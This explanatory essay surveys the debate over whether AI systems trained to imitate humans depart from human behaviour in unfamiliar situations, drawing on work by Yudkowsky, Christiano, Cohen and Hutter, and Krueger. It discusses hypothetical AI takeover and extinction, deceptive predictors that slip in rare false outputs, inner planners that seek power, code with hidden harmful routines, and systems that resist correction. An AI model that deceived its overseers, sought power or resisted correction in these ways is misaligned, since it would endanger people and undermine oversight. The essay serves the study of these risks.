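# Whether AI systems that imitate humans depart from human behaviour in unfamiliar situations

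## Imitation, deviation and distribution shift explained

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else doing it. Researchers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Anyone can demonstrate how to pick up a cup, but it is hard to write a numerical score that is high for every good grasp and low for every bad one (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). The person who demonstrates the task is the *demonstrator*, and the system that learns to act as the demonstrator would is the *imitator*. A demonstrator can also be a scripted program or another trained system (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*), but the dispute here is mostly about human demonstrators.

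That dispute concerns situations the records don't cover. An imitator that has learned from a careful person may keep behaving as that person would. But it may also have tendencies the person lacks, and these may not show until it meets a situation unlike any it learned from.

### Copying a clerk

A firm might want an AI system to imitate a clerk who approves or rejects employees' expense claims. It has a year of the clerk's files, each holding a claim and the decision on it. The claim is a *state* (or situation), the decision is an *action*, and a rule that gives each action a probability in each state is a *policy*. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest and most common way to copy the clerk's policy, trains the imitator on the files alone. The imitator learns to predict the clerk's decision from the claim, and in use its prediction becomes the decision. It has no further contact with the clerk,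 and during training it never sees what its own decisions lead to. Other methods keep the clerk involved, for instance by asking the clerk for the right answer in situations that the imitator's own decisions have led to.

Training usually scores predictions by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to what the clerk actually did. If the clerk approved a hotel bill and the imitator had given approval a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the imitator to lower the average loss over all the files.

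Log loss rewards an imitator for matching the clerk's frequencies, whether or not the clerk's decisions are right. Suppose the clerk approves 80% of taxi fares that come without a receipt, and nothing in the files explains which ones. An imitator that gives approval a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 nats on these claims. One that gives 0.95 has a loss of 0.64, and one that is certain of approval has an infinite loss the first time the clerk rejects a claim. The imitator that reproduces the clerk's inconsistency therefore gets the best score, even if the firm shouldn't be paying for those taxis.

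*Exact imitation* means giving every action the same probability as the demonstrator would in every situation, including those absent from the recorded data. *Approximate imitation* means a close but imperfect match in situations like the recorded ones. According to *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay from the blog of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, most realistic systems cannot match a human exactly in any rich domain, so in practice they can only imitate approximately.

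How much we should trust an approximate imitation of a person depends on how we measure its closeness to that person. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, compares an imitator that is exactly like a given person but slightly less intelligent with one that merely passes for human to a human judge. Yudkowsky would trust the first a good deal, but the second could differ from the person in any way the judge cannot detect.

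Training methods have the same problem. Some replace log loss with a distinguisher, a second system that tries to tell the imitator's output from the human's. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of an imitator that produces convincing photographs of cat drawings with hidden messages that the distinguisher cannot find. Log loss avoids this failure, but it is a poor measure of how good the imitation is in absolute terms. A loss of 0.50 nats might be the best possible, as with the taxi fares, or it might be very bad. A distinguisher, by contrast, can check a Sudoku grid and detect that the imitator never solves puzzles that people always solve.

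### Two ways for situations to become unfamiliar

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the imitator encounters in use. It has two sources, which matter to the dispute in different ways.

The world may change, for example when the firm opens an office in Osaka and claims arrive in yen with receipts of a kind the clerk never handled. Large datasets do not eliminate this problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observe in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that developers of self-driving cars keep running into unprecedented road conditions despite the enormous amounts of driving they have recorded. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that distribution shift is inevitable in general settings and that many safety failures come from wrong behaviour under it. A cautious imitator could decline to rule on the yen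 claims and pass them to the clerk. Stopping or asking the demonstrator instead of acting is called *abstention*.

The imitator's own earlier actions may also cause the shift, which is then called a *self-induced shift*. Suppose the imitator approves a few padded restaurant bills that the clerk would have queried. Staff notice, and the next month they submit larger bills with weaker excuses. Soon the imitator is ruling on claims that the clerk never saw, because the clerk's strictness had deterred people from filing them. Santana gives the example of a robot that slightly misjudges a turn and ends up in a dead end that no demonstration included. Its predictions are worse there, so its next move is probably worse too. This growth of small mistakes, each leading to less familiar situations, is called *compounding error*. It depends on the *horizon*, written H, which is the number of steps for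 which the imitator acts.

An exact imitator would cause no self-induced shift. If it took each action as often as the clerk would in the same situation, it would meet the situations the clerk would have met. It would still have to handle the yen claims from Osaka, but so would the clerk, and we can't tell from the files how well the clerk would handle them.

### Kinds of deviation

Suppose the imitator disagrees with the clerk on 20 claims out of 1,000, each worth £100. If the disagreements are *random error*, equally likely to be wrong approvals or wrong rejections, they roughly cancel, and the firm pays out within a few hundred pounds of what the clerk would have paid. If the imitator instead wrongly approves 20 claims from senior managers, the firm pays £2,000 more than it would have with the clerk, and the managers can learn to rely on these approvals. This is a *systematic deviation*,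 a recurring departure from the demonstrator in a consistent direction. The imitator agrees with the clerk 98% of the time in both cases, so accuracy alone cannot show whether an imitator has tendencies of its own.

A deviation from what the firm wants can be *inherited* from the demonstrator or *added* by learning. If the clerk waves claims through on Friday afternoons and the imitator does the same, the imitator has inherited the deviation by copying faithfully. Its leniency towards managers was added by learning, since the clerk never showed it. Santana lists sources of both kinds. Human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, so even a perfect copy of them performs worse than intended. Learning can add deviations because the network may be too small to represent the demonstrator's policy, the demonstrations may leave out part of the task, and the sensors may be noisy.

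Within the files, the two kinds are easy to separate because we can check what the clerk did. In a new situation, the only sure test is to put the clerk there as well, which is often impossible. If an imitator does something alarming in circumstances no human has faced, it may have departed from its demonstrator, or it may have correctly shown what the demonstrator would have done. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from that ambiguity.

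### KL divergence and its direction

The standard measure of the gap between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over every action a. In words: draw actions from P, and average how much more probable each one was under P than under Q, on a logarithmic scale. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

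Log loss includes KL(clerk || imitator). Because the clerk splits 80:20 on the taxi fares, no predictor can average a log loss below 0.50 nats on them. The overconfident imitator scored 0.64, and the extra 0.14 is exactly KL(clerk || imitator). Lowering the log loss therefore means lowering KL(clerk || imitator) on the kinds of claim in the files.

The KL divergence can change greatly with the order of the two names. Suppose the clerk never pays the same claim twice, while the imitator pays a duplicate 1% of the time. KL(clerk || imitator) averages over what the clerk does, and the clerk always refuses. The imitator refuses with probability 0.99, so the divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. KL(imitator || clerk) averages over what the imitator does, so it includes the term 0.01 × ln(0.01/0), which is infinite. This reflects the fact that a single paid duplicate is enough to establish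 with certainty that the clerk didn't handle the claim.

If 1,000 duplicates arrive and the imitator has an independent 1% chance of paying each one, the probability that it refuses them all is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. On average, it will pay ten. It will almost certainly pay at least one, which the clerk would never do, even though the divergence looked negligible for a single decision.

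Training makes only KL(human || imitator) small, because the data come from the human. An action the human never takes does not appear in the data, so training penalises the imitator for it only through the small amount of probability it takes away from the correct answer. More data and better training can shrink the 1% probability of such an action, but a small divergence in this direction does not require it to be zero. How much this matters depends on the action, since ten duplicate taxi fares are a nuisance but some actions do harm the first time they are taken.

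### Where imitation is in use

Robot control is the classic application of imitation. Foster and colleagues trace it from a self-driving vehicle of 1988 through helicopter flight to recent work on navigation and on controlling robots from camera images. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano also includes systems that recognise objects, translate or transcribe speech, since they copy human labellers, translators and transcribers. Social scientists use language models in place of people to answer surveys and take part in experiments. For that purpose, any departure from human behaviour is an error, even if it does no harm.

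Most of the argument is about language models, and imitation is only part of how developers make them. The first stage is text prediction. The model reads some text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and incurs a log loss that depends on what the writer actually wrote. This produces a *base model*. Its demonstrator is everyone who wrote the training text, so "what the human would do" here means what some writer would plausibly have written next. A second round of imitation often follows, on examples of human experts following instructions, as the explainer *What is imitation learning?* describes.

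*Reinforcement learning* usually comes next. It makes actions more likely when they earn a higher score, whether or not a human would take them. This stage is not imitation, and it can make a model behave very differently from its demonstrators. Developers have commonly limited this change with a penalty on KL(new model || base model). This is the strict direction of KL, so the penalty is large when the new model often does what the base model almost never does. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained this way.

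However, the restraint is only as good as the base model. Cohen and colleagues show that closeness to the base model does not guarantee closeness to the human. If the human never takes some action, the base model takes it occasionally, and the new model takes it exactly as often as the base model, then the new model's divergence from the base model is zero but its divergence from the human is infinite. When a finished chatbot behaves in a way no person would, the cause may be imperfect imitation or the reinforcement learning that came after it, so experiments on base models are the cleaner test of imitation alone.

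### The competing views

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would stay at least enough like the human not to cause human extinction. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, suspects that an imitator may instead learn to plan in a way that is similar but not identical to the human's, and so acquire dangerous goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter attribute related arguments to Yudkowsky and to Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Wei Dai, replying in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), argues that people themselves may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that a faithful copy would share this weakness.

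Learning theorists study the size of an imitator's errors, not its character or aims. Given how well the imitator matches the recorded actions, they ask how far its performance can fall short of the demonstrator's over H steps, and how quickly that shortfall grows with H. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the demonstrator is good at the task.

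## The view that an imitator keeps the character of the human it copies

Yudkowsky doubts most plans that rely on imitation, but he accepts this view's central premise. His 2018 *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* criticises a plan for building powerful AI safely. Christiano wanted to train a system to imitate a trustworthy person working for a short time, have many copies work together on problems too hard for one, and then train a new imitator to copy the whole group. Although Yudkowsky expected the plan to fail, he granted that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly the human's *alignment* properties, meaning that its aims and conduct would be as good or as bad as the human's. He said he would more or less trust Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman with "the keys to the universe", and expected them to hand the keys back later.

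The concession is true almost by definition, since an exact imitator does what its demonstrator would do in any situation, however strange. If the expense clerk would refuse a kind of bribe that nobody has yet offered, so would the copy.

The essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* considers an emulation made by scanning a person's brain and running it on a computer. This emulation would handle new tasks as the person would, because the same brain would be working on them. The essay predicts that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, though torture could change that, and so could running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. But the essay also expresses doubt that training a huge neural network to imitate people is safe by default. The prediction about emulations is therefore useful only to the extent that we can build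 something close enough to an exact copy.

### The X-and-only-X problem

Yudkowsky was interested in exact imitation because it would avoid a difficulty he calls *X-and-only-X*. We can often check that a result has some property X that we want, but it is much harder to check that it has only X and no harmful property Y.

His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can test each candidate program on thousands of scrambled cubes and score it on its success rate and the number of moves it needs. Suppose one candidate also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. If it solves cubes as well as the other candidates, it gets the same score, so training that selects for high scores won't favour a program that sends no signals. In Christiano's slightly different version, reinforcement learning selects a system only for X, but selecting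 hard for X may produce a system that itself works towards Y.

A team can write a score for X and start training, but to write one that also rules out every harmful Y, it would have to know all the Ys in advance. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a safe project, while less careful competitors carried on.

An imitator trained on a programmer's work scores well when it predicts the programs she writes, whether or not they solve the cube. She has no wish to turn memory chips into a transmitter and probably doesn't know how, so an exact imitator's programs wouldn't do it either, even if nobody had thought of the possibility. They would contain her usual bugs at her usual rate, but nothing she wouldn't have written.

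Rewarding a system for her approval does not give the same protection, because her approval becomes the X and the Y can be anything she fails to notice when she reads the program.

### Cohen and Hutter's argument from good imitation

In a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They do not assume that the imitator is an exact copy.

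1. Training directs the imitator towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a human's.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
4. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and an easy one to recognise.
5. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it will probably not do this.

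Cohen and Hutter conclude that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists. They argue that if training aims a powerful optimisation process at a safe target, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to give an account in which every step is plausible. They devote most of their paper to disputing six such accounts. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. A reinforcement learner can score higher with a plan that no human would attempt, but an imitator that produced such a plan would be making a prediction error.

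The argument applies only to pure imitators, not to a chatbot that was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. This is true even if that training used the KL penalty, which Cohen and colleagues showed to be weak.

Step 5 assumes that the imitator also imitates well in situations outside its training data. Training compares it with humans only in recorded situations, and no record shows a person who was able to take over the world deciding whether to do it. Cohen and Hutter describe the finished system as predicting human actions "in arbitrary contexts", so "imitate well" has to include contexts like that one. The imitation doesn't have to be exact. The imitator may choose different words, plan badly or misjudge people in the new situation, and the conclusion still holds as long as its errors don't include seizing control and letting everyone die.

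The 2025 paper bases this claim about imitators in general on the word "advanced". A system able to outmanoeuvre all of humanity should also be able to work out that humans don't behave this way. The paper doesn't derive the claim from the imitator's accuracy on the recorded data. Cohen and Hutter (2021) proved a formal result of roughly that kind in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They put an upper limit on how probable an event becomes under their imitator if it would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. However, their imitator keeps asking the demonstrator for more data when it is uncertain.

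That argument is stronger for imitators than for reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner could understand what people want and still do something else, because its understanding doesn't determine its score. An imitator's actions are its predictions of what a human would do, so if it knows what a human would do and training has worked as intended, it has no other basis for acting. Critics of the argument doubt that training reliably works as intended in situations where there are no data.

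I would put less weight on step 2 than on step 3.

No human has ever had the means to control all of humanity, so we cannot learn from history whether people would refrain if they could. Many have taken as much power as they could get, and an accurate imitation of an ambitious person might do the same. Far fewer people want everyone dead, since even a tyrant usually wants subjects and has friends and family. The argument is therefore a better reason to believe that an imitator would not exterminate humanity than that it would not rule it.

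Very few people would accept extinction, but some would. Log loss rewards an imitator for matching the frequencies of human behaviour, so a good imitator of people in general would accept extinction about as often as people in the same position. Even a rare disposition could matter if many copies were running. Copying one carefully chosen person would reduce this risk.

An imitator might never have the means to take control. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the humans it copies. In that case, a single copy of one person is about as dangerous as that person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disputes this limit because developers train models on almost all available text rather than on one person's behaviour. Such a model can also use software tools and write new ones. Computers can search through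 options faster than any human, as the Go program AlphaGo did, and can exchange information faster than people in a team can speak or write. If imitators gain these advantages, limited ability will no longer prevent them from taking control, and their safety will depend on whether they have kept a human character.

### Three measures of closeness

Yudkowsky did not claim to know how fast the guarantee weakens as a copy becomes less exact. He argued that this depends on what it means for a copy to be "close", and he considered three meanings.

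The first kind of closeness is a small numerical distance between the imitator's outputs and the human's. A small difference can still have a large effect. If the programmer's cube solver is 20,000 characters long and the imitator's version differs in 60 of them, the two are 99.7% identical, but 60 characters may be enough to call a hidden routine. Random changes of that size would usually just break the program, while changes chosen to do harm could leave it working and add the transmitter. Yudkowsky therefore expected the X-and-only-X guarantee to fail very quickly under this kind of closeness if the changes were chosen intelligently.

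The second is a slightly less intelligent copy, which Yudkowsky would trust a good deal. His example is Christiano with five fewer IQ points. It might write a slower cube solver or miss a bug, but it would have no more reason than Christiano to hide a transmitter in the program. Yudkowsky's trust depends on our knowing for sure that lower intelligence is the only difference. This condition is hard to meet, because a worse score on the training data shows that the imitator differs from the person, but not whether the difference is lower intelligence or something else.

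The third meaning is that the imitator passes a Turing test, in which a human judge converses with it and cannot tell it from a person. Passing rules out any Y that the judge would notice before the test ends. Yudkowsky thought that the Ys a judge would miss include many lethal ones, so passing the test is just another X. He argued that, for the same reason, people cannot make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its outputs.

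Developers usually train on log loss rather than any of these three. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* calculates how slowly log loss exposes a rare deviation. As Yudkowsky understood an earlier version of Christiano's plan, developers would train a million varied predictors of human behaviour, hoping that at least one aimed only to predict faithfully. They would then use observations of real people to eliminate the others.

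Suppose that a large group of copies exchanges a quadrillion messages while working on a problem, and that corrupting a billion of them is enough to control the answer. A dishonest predictor then needs to reserve only a millionth of its probability for false messages. It gives each thing the human really does 0.999999 times the probability that an honest predictor gives it, so each observation counts against it by only a millionth of a nat. After n observations, the odds have moved against it by a factor of

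(1 / 0.999999)ⁿ ≈ e^(n / 1,000,000).

A million observations give a factor of about 2.7, and seven million give about 1,100. Some of the million predictors could gain a similar advantage through lucky bets, so Yudkowsky doubled the requirement to 14 million. Each observation is one day of a person's thinking, so the total is about 38,000 years of human thought.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of observations per bad predictor would be enough. He had become pessimistic about using a large collection of predictors anyway, partly because a million might be too few. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal to the plan, and thought even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would be.

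### Why exact imitation is harder than superior skill

Yudkowsky argues that imitating a human at something is harder than beating them at it. A program could beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, just by finding stronger moves than his, but to fool a scholar of his games it would have to find the moves he would have played, including his characteristic mistakes. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because they would need all the calculator's abilities as well as their own.

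Yudkowsky infers that a machine able to pass a strong Turing test would probably be smarter than any human. To imitate a person exactly, a machine would have to be able to learn something equivalent to an entire human brain, and he doesn't see how such a machine could be anything less than a superintelligence. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get safety from exact imitation, because dangerous AI may arrive well before the exact imitator does, and the system that learns to imitate would itself be an extremely powerful AI that nobody yet has grounds to trust.

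*Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that imitating a person can take more computation when the imitator is trained by log loss than when it only has to behave like the person. A program that behaves like the person can produce an action in one run, but log loss requires the imitator to assign a probability to the action the person actually took. If the person does something once in 1,000 similar cases, a simulation of them would have to run many thousands of times to estimate that frequency well. The gap disappears if what the imitator can observe fully determines the person's next action, since one run then gives both the action and its probability. The essay therefore proposes giving the imitator recordings from the person's brain and making them increasingly out of date during training, so that it has to predict the choice instead of reading it directly from the recordings.

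*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* provides some evidence on how prediction relates to general ability. It compares people and language models at guessing the next *token*, a word or a piece of one. People were consistently worse at naming the right token and at estimating probabilities than even Fairseq-125M, a small model of about the size and quality of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

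This supports Yudkowsky's claim that predicting behaviour is a different task from producing it, since people write text but are very bad at predicting it. It also weakens the inference from good imitation to superintelligence, because Fairseq-125M predicts text better than people do but is far less capable than they are at almost everything else. Quite limited systems can evidently imitate people approximately, even if they cannot do so exactly.

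### Christiano's reply

Christiano largely agreed with this and denied that his plan depended on perfect imitation, which he did not find plausible. He thought a system becomes misaligned because some optimisation process, in training or inside the system, selects for outcomes that people don't want. He aimed to build weak agents that do no such optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimisation, and repeat the process.

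On this approach, the source of an imitator's mistakes matters more than the mistakes themselves. Christiano expected his imitators to "mess up all over the place". A clumsy imitator of the programmer would write many cube solvers that crash, but almost never one that works perfectly and also transmits phone signals, because that takes a long series of coordinated choices and nothing in the system would select for them. The numerical measure of closeness failed against intelligently chosen changes, and Christiano wanted the imitator to contain nothing that would choose such changes.

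He proposed two ways to achieve this, both of which he considered hard problems. In *informed oversight*, a smarter overseer that can see into the weaker agent's reasoning checks whether the agent chose an action for a harmful side effect. For *reliability*, developers search for the situations where an agent is most likely to behave badly, or try to understand or prove enough about its internal workings to rule out such behaviour.

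One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* accused Christiano of claiming to have removed all pressure towards misalignment. He replied that this was his goal and that he had not claimed to have achieved it. He listed three sources of pressure he was still struggling with. People may deliberately optimise to stay competitive. Some ideas may spread through a group of copies because they are good at spreading. The human policy may also sometimes produce harmful goal-directed reasoning, either at random or in particular situations.

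Another commenter suggested that an imperfect copy might be good enough if it is *corrigible*, meaning that it doesn't resist correction. An assistant that is competent, avoids catastrophes and lets its operators correct it need not share every human value, so the copy can be less exact. The commenter thought this would depend on whether a roughly corrigible system would still accept correction, or whether small copying errors would be enough to make it resist.

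Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for the *Alignment Newsletter*, said the difficulty of exact imitation was one of his two greatest worries about the plan. He was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers developed strong tools for seeing inside neural networks, but much less optimistic if it also required formal verification. Christiano said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible.

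## The view that an imperfect imitator acquires aims of its own

Christiano expected his imitators to make many mistakes but hoped that nothing inside them would select those mistakes to serve a purpose. The opposing view is that an imitator might contain a process that does select them this way.

An imitator would need an *inner agent*, a part of the trained system that has a goal and chooses outputs to achieve it, to be dangerous in the way proponents of this view fear. Developers wouldn't have to build one deliberately, because they don't specify the procedure a trained network carries out. Training adjusts the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions improve.

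The six arguments for catastrophe that Cohen and Hutter dispute come from blog posts, a tweet, a short story and one long technical paper. Most involve an inner agent. Some of the people who proposed these arguments hold them only tentatively. Christiano thinks his may be correct for the AI systems people will build, and Krueger was very unsure how much his mattered.

### Predicting people and being one

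Yudkowsky has defended a more basic claim, that a system trained to predict people need not resemble them internally. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues this about GPTs, the family of language models behind ChatGPT.

1. Training scores a GPT on the probability it gives to each next word in a vast collection of internet text.
2. Some of that text takes more intelligence to predict than it took to write.
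3. Training therefore keeps favouring improvements even after the system has passed the writers' level of ability.
4. So the training task is different from being a human, and harder.
5. It would be surprising if a system that became good at this task did so by thinking as humans do.

A web page with lines such as "8,633 = 89 × 97" illustrates step 2. The writer picked two prime numbers and multiplied them, but a predictor sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but factoring the product is far harder. Yudkowsky also mentions the results section of a scientific paper, which reports something that perhaps nobody could have foreseen, and prose that someone spent days polishing but a GPT has to predict on the fly. Even human mistakes are harder to predict than to make. For example, an actress who knows a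 man well enough to reproduce his mistakes on cue is less error-prone than he is.

Most of the published replies accept step 3 and dispute what follows. One commenter accused Yudkowsky of arguing for a modest claim, that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, while making a bolder one in the title, that GPTs *are* predictors and not imitators. Knowing what task a system was trained on isn't enough to tell what kind of system it became.

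Another commenter considered step 4 invalid as it stood, because a human brain also has a task at which it could always improve, such as predicting the signals from its own eyes. We can compare the difficulty of two tasks only after deciding how well each must be done. Predicting those signals well enough to live as a typical person is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but mostly because the required standard is lower.

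A defender replied that the essay's only claim is that performance on the training task can improve beyond human ability. This is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, but many people fail to recognise that it is true of text prediction. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was the intended reading of the essay.

On that reading, Yudkowsky is right, but the essay gives no reason to expect unusual behaviour. A perfect predictor that acts by sampling from its own predictions is an exact imitator, however alien its inner workings are. The essay does undermine one source of reassurance. A brain emulation should handle new tasks as the person would because it works the same way as the person's brain, but we can't assume this of a predictor. If a predictor works differently from a person but its outputs match on the recorded text, the difference can show only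 in situations unlike those in the records. The argument therefore depends on distribution shift, but it doesn't specify which unfamiliar situations would trigger a departure. It also doesn't establish how the predictor would differ from the human, so it gives no reason to expect the predictor to have an aim of its own.

A predictor that can play any character might also play a dangerous one. Branwen's (2022) *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* is a fictional account of an AI takeover, based on real machine-learning research. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct its implicit argument, in which an imitator treats its recent actions as part of the origin story of a superintelligence, predicts how the story continues, and so takes control and causes human extinction. Text that reads like the start of such a story triggers this behaviour, and no distribution shift is needed because people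 have written many stories of this kind. Cohen and Hutter reply that there is no reason to expect an imitator to favour this explanation of its data over the true one unless somebody sets the story up, as the creator of ChaosGPT did by telling a language-model agent to destroy humanity. Even then, it would continue the story as a human author would, and human authors who can describe a machine conquering a fictional world can't write a plan that would work in the real one. This is a good answer to the extinction scenario, but an imitator playing a villain with access to email and a bank account could still do lesser harm, such as committing the ordinary frauds that novelists know how to describe.

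### A planner inside the predictor

People make plans, so a good imitator of people has to be able to plan. Yudkowsky made this point in a tweet in January 2023, and Cohen and Hutter build an argument for catastrophe around it:

1. If an imitator can simulate humans working out how to reach a goal, the ability to do such reasoning exists somewhere inside it.
2. The part that does the reasoning will probably discover that it can best achieve its ends by gaining control over humans, so it will do that.

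The words they quote from the tweet support only step 1. Their main objection to step 2 is that a planner does nothing by itself. Suppose the imitator is simulating a manager who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and make payments. The planner takes in the goal, the available actions and their likely effects, and returns a list of keystrokes, which the imitator uses to predict what the manager would type. Nothing has sent the emails or made the payments, so no computers get made.

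The plan would take effect directly only if the planner's available actions were writing values into the memory of the machine it was running on. The manager doesn't plan in those terms, so simulating the manager never requires such planning. Cohen and Hutter add that human planning is a bit lazy and usually stops at a good enough answer. To predict people, an imitator needs to simulate that kind of planning, not the kind that would use every available resource.

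This reply defeats step 2. If developers connect the imitator to real email and a real bank account, its predicted keystrokes will have real effects, but the keystrokes are still what the manager would have typed in pursuit of the manager's aims. Any danger then comes from the manager being imitated. The argument doesn't depend on distribution shift, since the planner is supposed to pursue its own ends once it is capable enough. This counts against the argument, because a planner that did so during training would make the predictions worse, and training would correct it.

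In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the inner part has a goal from the start. He reasoned that predicting well requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever directs that thinking must be aiming at an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, so a capable enough director would seize them. Cohen and Hutter reply that the director needs a model of what its choices do, and that the simplest adequate model covers only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. A model in which its choices also affect the Earth, perhaps through some electrical side effect of the hardware, is more complicated without explaining any more of what the director has observed, because engineers build computers to prevent such effects. Knowing a lot about the Earth doesn't remove the extra complexity, since the director would still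 need a rule for how each possible choice would change events there. Discovering that its computations can affect the outside world would trigger the attempt to seize resources, and this could happen on familiar data, without distribution shift. The reply is convincing for a system that is scored on one prediction at a time in training, but weaker for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the later effects of a choice also count towards the score.

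### Planning well as the simpler explanation

Krueger's argument depends on how a learner chooses between explanations that fit the data equally well. A *simplicity prior* is a tendency to favour the explanation that takes less information to state. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues as follows:

1. A flexible learner with a reasonable simplicity prior, trained to imitate human decisions, should arrive at a good approximation of the process that produces them, and that process involves planning.
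2. It probably won't arrive at exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore plan in a way that doesn't match human interests, and such a planner is likely to seek things like power and resources as a means to its ends.

Krueger gives the example of a human who plans only a limited distance ahead, or who sees an upper limit to how good an outcome can be. An AI imitating this person might infer the planning process without the limit. Cohen and Hutter state the underlying intuition more strongly, claiming that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would".

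Suppose a shop manager orders stock to make as much profit as possible by the end of the year and ignores anything later. "Maximise profit" is a shorter rule than "maximise profit up to 31 December", and both may produce the same thousand routine orders. Then the region's only wholesaler comes up for sale. The manager would ignore it, because the purchase would take five years to pay off. An imitator that had learned the shorter rule would buy the wholesaler and use it to put pressure on every other shop in town. The imitator departs from the manager's behaviour when the missing time limit matters. The argument needs distribution shift, because training would have penalised the shorter rule if the records had contained such situations.

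By a rough calculation, a few records can be enough to restore the limit. An idealised learner halves a rule's initial weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the year-end limit takes 20 bits to state, the rule without it starts with an advantage of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. Suppose the records show the manager passing up a long-term investment, a choice with a probability of 90% under the rule with the limit and 1% under the rule without it. That record shifts the odds towards the rule with the limit by a factor of 90. Four such records shift them by a factor of about 66 million, which puts the correct rule ahead by more than 60 to one. The learner should therefore pick up a human limit that shows even occasionally in the records, but it could easily miss one that never does.

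Cohen and Hutter think that human limits show in every context. If optimal planning means taking over the world first just to be sure of success, no human has ever planned optimally. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a planner. Even if people's actions happen to be optimal in a few contexts, the learner has to explain the whole dataset, and an explanation in which people plan perfectly in those contexts but act like people everywhere else would be oddly cumbersome. Being almost right doesn't help an explanation either, because training selects for fit to the data, and if a small edit would improve the fit, an advanced learner will probably make it.

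This rules out the planner that is optimal in everything, but it only partly answers Krueger's own example. The shop's records include nothing like the wholesaler that would have tested the year-end limit, so adding the limit wouldn't improve the fit and training wouldn't favour it. Most human limits show up far more often, because people are impatient, lazy or scrupulous in small ways every day. A learner that picks up these general traits may well extend them to new cases. An imitator is most likely to miss the limits that people have but almost never need, such as a willingness to decline enormous power when offered it.

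Krueger has also questioned whether neural networks compare finished explanations. A network might suddenly learn the general idea that people plan, and only later learn the particular shortcuts and restrictions they plan with. In the meantime, it would plan without human limits. This period is not very dangerous in behaviour cloning, because the network doesn't act in the world while it trains and its predictions would still be visibly poor. It would matter if developers deployed the system too early, or if the planner could somehow preserve itself through the rest of training.

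Krueger conceded that mistakes in imitating the human may be relatively harmless and that the approximation may be good enough. An imitator that planned for two years instead of one would usually just order a little more stock. Serious harm requires both a missing limit and a situation in which ignoring that limit brings an enormous gain. Krueger also suggested restricting the learner to models that can't plan, but such a learner would presumably be worse at imitating people who plan.

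### Beings who choose the data

Christiano's 2016 argument takes the preference for simplicity much further. An ideal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, regardless of how long the program takes to run. This weighting is called the *Solomonoff prior*. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument using a predictor of what a particular person will type next.

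1. Many programs predict the typing. One simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the entire universe from the beginning and then picks out the person, and it may be shorter, because the universe probably had a simpler starting state than anyone's office does.
2. Other short programs simulate different universes, and in some of these, intelligent life evolves and spreads.
3. Such beings could work out that predictors elsewhere give weight to programs like the one that generates their universe, and that they can therefore influence anyone who relies on the predictions.
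4. They could simulate our world and output correct predictions of the typing, so that their program keeps its weight.
5. At an important moment they could output a false prediction that serves their interests, for instance one that leads people to build an AI with the beings' values.

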